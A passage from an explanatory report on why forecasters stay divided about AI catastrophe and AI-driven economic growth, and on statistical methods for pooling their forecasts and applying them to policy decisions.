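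Other features of the event make it weak evidence about the arguments. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry because they had just listened to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares were also the two people on stage. They asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, which could have changed how much people thought they had known.

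No one checked whether the change lasted. The survey measured opinions within minutes of the event, whereas participants in FRI's 2023 project had weeks to hear objections and reconsider. A newcomer who raised their estimate after the talk might have lowered it again after an hour with Blake.

### Which explanations hold up

The data weaken two explanations for the 2023 result. The skeptics could restate most of the case for concern, so they cannot have remained unpersuaded mainly because they didn't know it. Different values probably weren't the cause either, since both sides regarded extinction as a disaster.

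Different priors, different readings of the same evidence, and long familiarity with the arguments all remain plausible explanations, and they can operate together. A person with a settled view of how the world changes will have heard most of the arguments, will have interpreted them in light of that view, and will learn little from hearing them again. Because the explanations overlap, their effects cannot be separated using the existing studies. The Harvard pattern suggests that familiarity matters more, but many of the 2022 superforecasters were new to the subject and still unmoved, which suggests differences in outlook or trust.

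Motivated reasoning may also explain why forecasters moved so little, but there is little direct evidence for it. No result in these studies requires it or rules it out. Someone protecting their reputation can give the same forecasts and write the same explanations as someone who honestly holds a different prior.

Personality may have influenced the results, but nobody gave the participants a personality test. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, which suggests they were more conscientious. Early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. However, FRI had recruited its skeptics from people who had already done well in a long tournament, which would favor diligent people whatever they thought about AI. Even if the groups did differ in personality, that might explain their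 initial disagreement but not why it persisted.

FRI has also not run the same kind of project on another subject where informed people are equally divided. If two groups argued for eight weeks about nuclear war or the long-run effects of climate change and changed their views just as little, the cause would probably be how people debate distant risks. If they changed their views much more, the small shift on AI would need an explanation specific to AI.

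Almost all of these comparisons measure beliefs about catastrophe, and discussion might affect forecasts of AI acceleration differently. If the main obstacle is that outcomes are too far off to check, discussion should change forecasts of research speed more, because people can check those within a year or two. If the obstacle is a general belief that the world changes slowly, forecasts of research speed should be nearly as hard to change as forecasts of extinction. Organizers could test this by having the same people debate both subjects and recording their forecasts on each before and after.

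## How to combine forecasts when two groups stay apart

A government deciding whether to prepare for a sudden economic boom needs to estimate how likely one is, even if forecasters disagree. It can pool their forecasts, which means combining them into a single number. When two groups are far apart, different pooling methods give very different numbers, and each method rests on an assumption about why people disagree.

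The 2023 forecasts of transformative growth by 2070 are a useful test because they concern AI acceleration, not catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues reported a median of 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the skeptics. The simplest way to begin is to treat these medians as two people's forecasts.

### Four ways to pool 43% and 2%

| Method | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.5% | One forecaster has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one |
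| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | Both have weighed the same evidence, and their judgment is equally good |
| Extremized geometric mean | 1.5% | Each has separate evidence, and both started from even odds |
| Median of everyone who answered | Depends on who answered | All the forecasters come from one population |

The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one of the two forecasters has the right probability but cannot tell which. Her probability is 0.5 × 43% + 0.5 × 2%, or 22.5%. This mean depends mostly on the higher forecast. If the skeptic cut his estimate a thousandfold, from 2% to 0.002%, the mean would fall only to 21.5%.

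The geometric mean works with odds. A probability of 43% means odds of 0.754 to 1, and 2% means odds of 0.0204 to 1. Their product is 0.0154, and its square root is 0.124, which converts back to a probability of 11%. Averaging the two log-odds gives the same answer. This method is very sensitive to low forecasts. If the skeptic's forecast fell to 0.002%, the pooled forecast would drop from 11% to 0.4%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero. At least one superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of zero, so organizers who use the method must first replace such answers with a small positive number, and their choice affects the result.

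When forecasters split into two camps, the median depends mostly on how many people the organizers recruited from each. The 2023 project had eleven skeptics, whose highest growth forecast was 11.2%, and eleven concerned participants, whose lowest was 15%. The median of all 22 forecasts is the midpoint of those two, 13.1%, which nobody forecast. One more skeptic would have moved it to 11.2%, and one more concerned participant would have moved it to 15%.

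The groups were less equal in size in 2022, when 34 superforecasters and only five AI experts answered the tournament's growth question. If each forecaster had given their group's median, the median of all 39 forecasts would have been the superforecasters' 2.75%. The arithmetic mean would have been 5.6% if each person were weighted equally and 13.9% if each group were.

Medians also may not add up to 100%, even when each forecaster's probabilities do. In a 2026 study of AI's economic effects, economists and AI experts divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their medians were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem in FRI's panel surveys by reporting averages for such questions.

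### What happens when new evidence arrives

The geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that if both forecasters learn the same thing, pooling their forecasts before they update gives the same result as pooling them afterward. For example, if both learn something that is three times as likely if transformative growth is coming as if it is not, the concerned forecaster rises from 43% to 69% and the skeptic from 2% to 5.8%.

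| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 27% |
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 38% |

The arithmetic mean gives two answers because it still weights both forecasters equally after one of them has predicted better. The concerned forecaster thought growth more likely, so she also thought this evidence more likely. A reader who adjusts the weights to reflect this would give her a weight of 64%, and the updated forecasts would then average 47%, the same result as averaging before updating.

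The choice between 11% and 22.5% therefore depends partly on why the forecasters disagree. The geometric mean is a sensible compromise if they share a general understanding of the economy and differ through errors of judgment. If they instead hold different views of how the world changes, and only one can be right, the arithmetic mean better describes the reader's position. The 2023 participants' comments suggest this second kind of disagreement, since they disagreed about which precedents mattered and which side had to prove its case. But a reader who uses the arithmetic mean should be prepared to change the weights as evidence comes in.

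### Extremizing and separate evidence

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than one. People extremize because a group can know more than any of its members. If two people have each found different reasons to think an event unlikely, someone who knew all the reasons would think it less likely than either does.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 4.2%, well below both forecasts. If they have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions, combining their forecasts adds no evidence. In that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17%. For a yes-or-no event and equally weighted experts, this method takes the geometric mean of their odds.

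For two forecasters with fully independent evidence who started at even odds, the right factor is two. That turns the 11% forecast of transformative growth into 1.5%, lower than the skeptic's own 2%. But even odds are a strange starting point for an event as unusual as transformative growth. With a common starting point, the rule is

combined odds = (odds of A × odds of B) / starting odds.

If both forecasters had started at 1%, the combined probability would be 60%. Each would have found evidence that raised their estimate, the skeptic's to 2% and the concerned forecaster's to 43%, and the combined evidence would be stronger than either's alone. If both had started at 11%, the combined probability would also be 11%. Extremizing can therefore move the pooled forecast a long way in either direction, and nobody asked the participants for their starting probabilities.

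The two groups also probably didn't have separate evidence, since each knew most of the other's arguments by the end of the project. Both forecasts would already reflect any evidence they shared, so extremizing would count it twice. The case for extremizing is stronger for FRI's panel surveys because the members answer on their own, but they follow much of the same news about AI. Leaving the pooled forecast unadjusted is safer without a way to measure how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

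### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

A pooled forecast of 22.5% could come from two people who both said 22.5% or from one who said 43% and one who said 2%. Splitting the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, shows the difference. It separates the doubt within each forecaster's own answer from the disagreement between them:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance of their average predictions.

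For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). The concerned forecaster's variance is 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.245, and the skeptic's is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.020, for an average of 0.132. Each forecast is 0.205 from their mean of 0.225, so the variance between them is 0.205 squared, or 0.042. The total variance is 0.132 + 0.042, or 0.174, and disagreement accounts for about 24% of it.

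If the two discussed it and both settled on 22.5%, the total would still be 0.174. They would no longer disagree, but a reader who had been relying on their average would be as unsure about growth as before.

Disagreement can account for a small share of the variance even when the ratio between two forecasts is large. At the end of the 2023 project, the medians for existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. That ratio is much larger than the one between the growth forecasts, yet disagreement accounts for only 11% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from the 20% forecast, because a person who gives an event a 20% chance is very unsure whether it will happen.

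In FRI's panel surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in forecasts came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between forecasters. These figures cover every question in the first three waves that let panelists express uncertainty, including questions about AI's use at work and its scores on mathematics tests. So if the forecasters came to agree but each remained as unsure as before, about half of the variation would remain.

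*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the dispute about growth. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. It separated disagreement about how fast AI will advance by 2030 from disagreement about what the economy will do at a given speed of AI progress.

An invented example in the study shows why the division is useful. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. If progress is not rapid, A expects 2% and B expects 2.4%. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing most of the gap. The two therefore disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

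The real forecasts of US growth showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the results for economists and AI experts together.

| Share of the variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within each expert's own forecast | 84% | 73% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 16% | 26% |
| Disagreement about the speed of AI progress | 0.4% | 0.3% |

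Karger, Kuusela and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will come. For 2050, this may overstate the disagreement about economic effects. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two experts who agree about 2030 but expect different progress over the next twenty years would be counted as disagreeing about economics. The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, and about three quarters of the disagreement on growth in 2050 arose within that combination. Experts disagreed more strongly about rapid progress, but that disagreement counted for less because they thought rapid progress unlikely.

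The result also depends on fitting bell curves to each person's forecasts and dropping some respondents, including 22% of the AI experts for growth in 2030. But the share attributed to the speed of AI progress is so small that modest errors would not change the ranking. The result suggests that agreement about AI progress up to 2030 would not produce agreement about growth.

Pooling whole distributions instead of single numbers raises the same choice between medians and means. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that US growth in 2050 would exceed 7%. When the researchers blended all the economists' distributions into one, the result gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4%. The blended distribution is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement with each other. It is more useful to a planner who mainly worries about extreme outcomes, although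 the study's main results are the medians.

### Whether track record can set the weights

Equal weights are hard to justify if one group has proved more accurate. The best available test is the 38 scored questions from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. The test could detect a lack of skill, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Overall accuracy therefore supports giving superforecasters and experts nearly equal weights.

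The questions about AI favor the experts. The first three results in the table are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

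The experts' median forecast for the gold medal was 2030, five years too late, and the superforecasters' was 2035, ten years too late.

A reader who had trusted the groups equally could use these ratios to reweight them. If she treated the four results as independent, she would multiply the ratios and trust the experts about 65 times as much. If she treated the results as one surprise about language models, she might use the typical ratio of about 2.8. For the 2023 growth forecasts, using the concerned group as a stand-in for the experts, a weight of 2.8 to 1 gives an arithmetic mean of 32%, and 65 to 1 gives 42%.

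These weights assume that people who predict test scores well also predict economic growth well. This assumption may be wrong, since the 2026 study found that experts who agree about AI can still disagree about growth. The people in the concerned group were also not the tournament's experts.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both cases the experts were further off because they had expected faster progress. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI well but climate technology badly, so the experts' lead on AI may come partly from general optimism about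 technology. However, the climate experts and AI experts were mostly different people, and each group may simply have been optimistic about its own field.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. If we weighted forecasts by accuracy on these questions, the rules would get at least as much weight as the people. But a rule that predicts no change would put world growth at about 3% indefinitely and give transformative growth almost no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence of an ability to predict when a trend will break, which is what people who debate AI acceleration disagree about.

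The test that found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk was weak. It covered only about three years and a fifth of the questions, so it could have missed a modest relationship. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues more broadly that tournament accuracy depends on clear-cut questions that leave out much of the messiness of real decisions.

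A small adjustment toward the experts seems reasonable for forecasts of AI's technical progress. The record gives much less guidance on growth, and almost none on extinction.

### What to report when the groups disagree

A single pooled number is the easiest to use, and the best argument for it is accuracy. On the 38 scored questions, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extending the trend. Pooling works well when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but less well when half of them share one mistake. If the right probability of transformative growth is either 2% or 43%, at least one group must share a mistake.

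FRI has generally published separate numbers for each group. Its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described experts and superforecasters as having different claims to knowledge about the future. Separate numbers keep the disagreement visible and do not depend on how many people the organizers recruited from each group. But they leave readers to decide how to use them, and group labels can hide larger differences within a group. In the 2026 study, the median forecast of US growth in 2050 was 2.5% among economists and 3% among AI experts, but the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 2.1% to 5.5%. A chart of every individual forecast would have shown readers more than the two medians did.

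Some readers favor one group's forecasts over the other's. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found that the tournament's superforecasters and experts gave very different forecasts, and he leans toward the superforecasters on the danger of engineered viruses. He considers the tournament the best available source because it gathered many people with forecasting records, exposed them to relevant expertise and rewarded them for accuracy. These reasons apply most strongly to the superforecasters, who had the records and spent months hearing from experts. Superforecasters are also less likely than experts to have entered the subject because they were already worried about it.

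On the other hand, their records come from questions about the near future, and their forecasts of recent AI progress were further off than the experts'. Using only one group's forecast also means acting as if the other group has no chance of being right. A reader who is 80% confident in the skeptics and 20% confident in the concerned group should put the probability of transformative growth at about 10%, five times the skeptics' forecast.

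In a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn proposes reporting more than a probability. "Belief" measures the evidence for an outcome, "Plausibility" measures what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it, and the gap between them is ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone guessing from the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

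Two people with the same probability can differ greatly on these measures. An expert who says 25% may have a lot of evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against it, which gives a Plausibility of 25%. Another who says 25% may have hardly any evidence, split the same way, and consider almost anything possible, which gives a Plausibility of nearly 100%. Lohn shows that the two sides of the 2023 project could even have had the same Belief in catastrophe while their probabilities differed 250-fold. They would then have disagreed about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much is unknown.

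Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. FRI did not ask these questions in 2023, so an analyst has to guess how to convert the growth forecasts. The table uses Yager's rule to combine 43% and 2%. This rule, one of the methods Lohn describes, counts conflict between experts as ignorance.

| What the rest of each forecast means | Belief in transformative growth | Plausibility |
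|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it will not happen | 0.9% | 44% |
| Ignorance | 44% | 100% |

The results range so widely because the forecasters never said which they meant. Dempster's rule, another method in Lohn's brief, sets the conflict aside. Applied to the first row, it gives 1.5% for both Belief and Plausibility, the same as extremizing. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and conflicting results, that none is always best, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He argues that the main benefit is clearer communication. The two extra questions would be easy to add to a survey, and the answers could show whether skeptics have strong evidence against rapid growth or see too little evidence for it. But people who have to act will still need to decide how to do so under ignorance, and a range from 0.9% to 44% often won't be enough to make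 that decision.

### When the choice changes a decision

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion now on plans for taxes and income support in case the economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The plans are useful only if that growth happens. If they would then save $200 billion, they are worth making if the probability of that growth exceeds 10/200, or 5%. The table shows how the decision varies with the possible saving.

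| Saving if growth arrives | Probability needed | Skeptic, 2% | Geometric mean, 11% | Arithmetic mean, 22.5% | Concerned, 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| $200 billion | 5% | Don't | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| $60 billion | 17% | Don't | Don't | Prepare | Prepare |
| $30 billion | 33% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Prepare |
| $20 billion | 50% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

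The two forecasters disagree about whether to act only if the probability needed to justify acting is between 2% and 43%. The choice between the two means affects the decision only if that probability is between 11% and 22.5%. A cheap precaution against a very large loss can be justified at a probability below 2%, so both forecasters can support it without settling their disagreement. One of the 2023 skeptics made much the same point about catastrophe.

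In a real example from biology, Clancy asked whether philanthropists should fund efforts to speed up science, which makes people richer and healthier but may also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Leaving aside the risk that civilization ends, his model favors faster science as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to the death rate. Both groups' forecasts in the tournament were well below that level, so the model favored faster science whichever group he believed.

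The answer changed when he included extinction, because the experts' estimate of the annual risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a bad idea for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a bad idea only for someone who values the future enormously.

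Pooling the two estimates would not avoid the problem, because the decision can depend on the type of average. If the break-even value of the future is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 200 years of present welfare with the arithmetic mean of the two risks, 1,200 years with the geometric mean and 14,000 years with the superforecasters' estimate. A philanthropist who valued the future at 1,000 years of present welfare would therefore fund faster science if they used the geometric mean, but not if they used the arithmetic mean.
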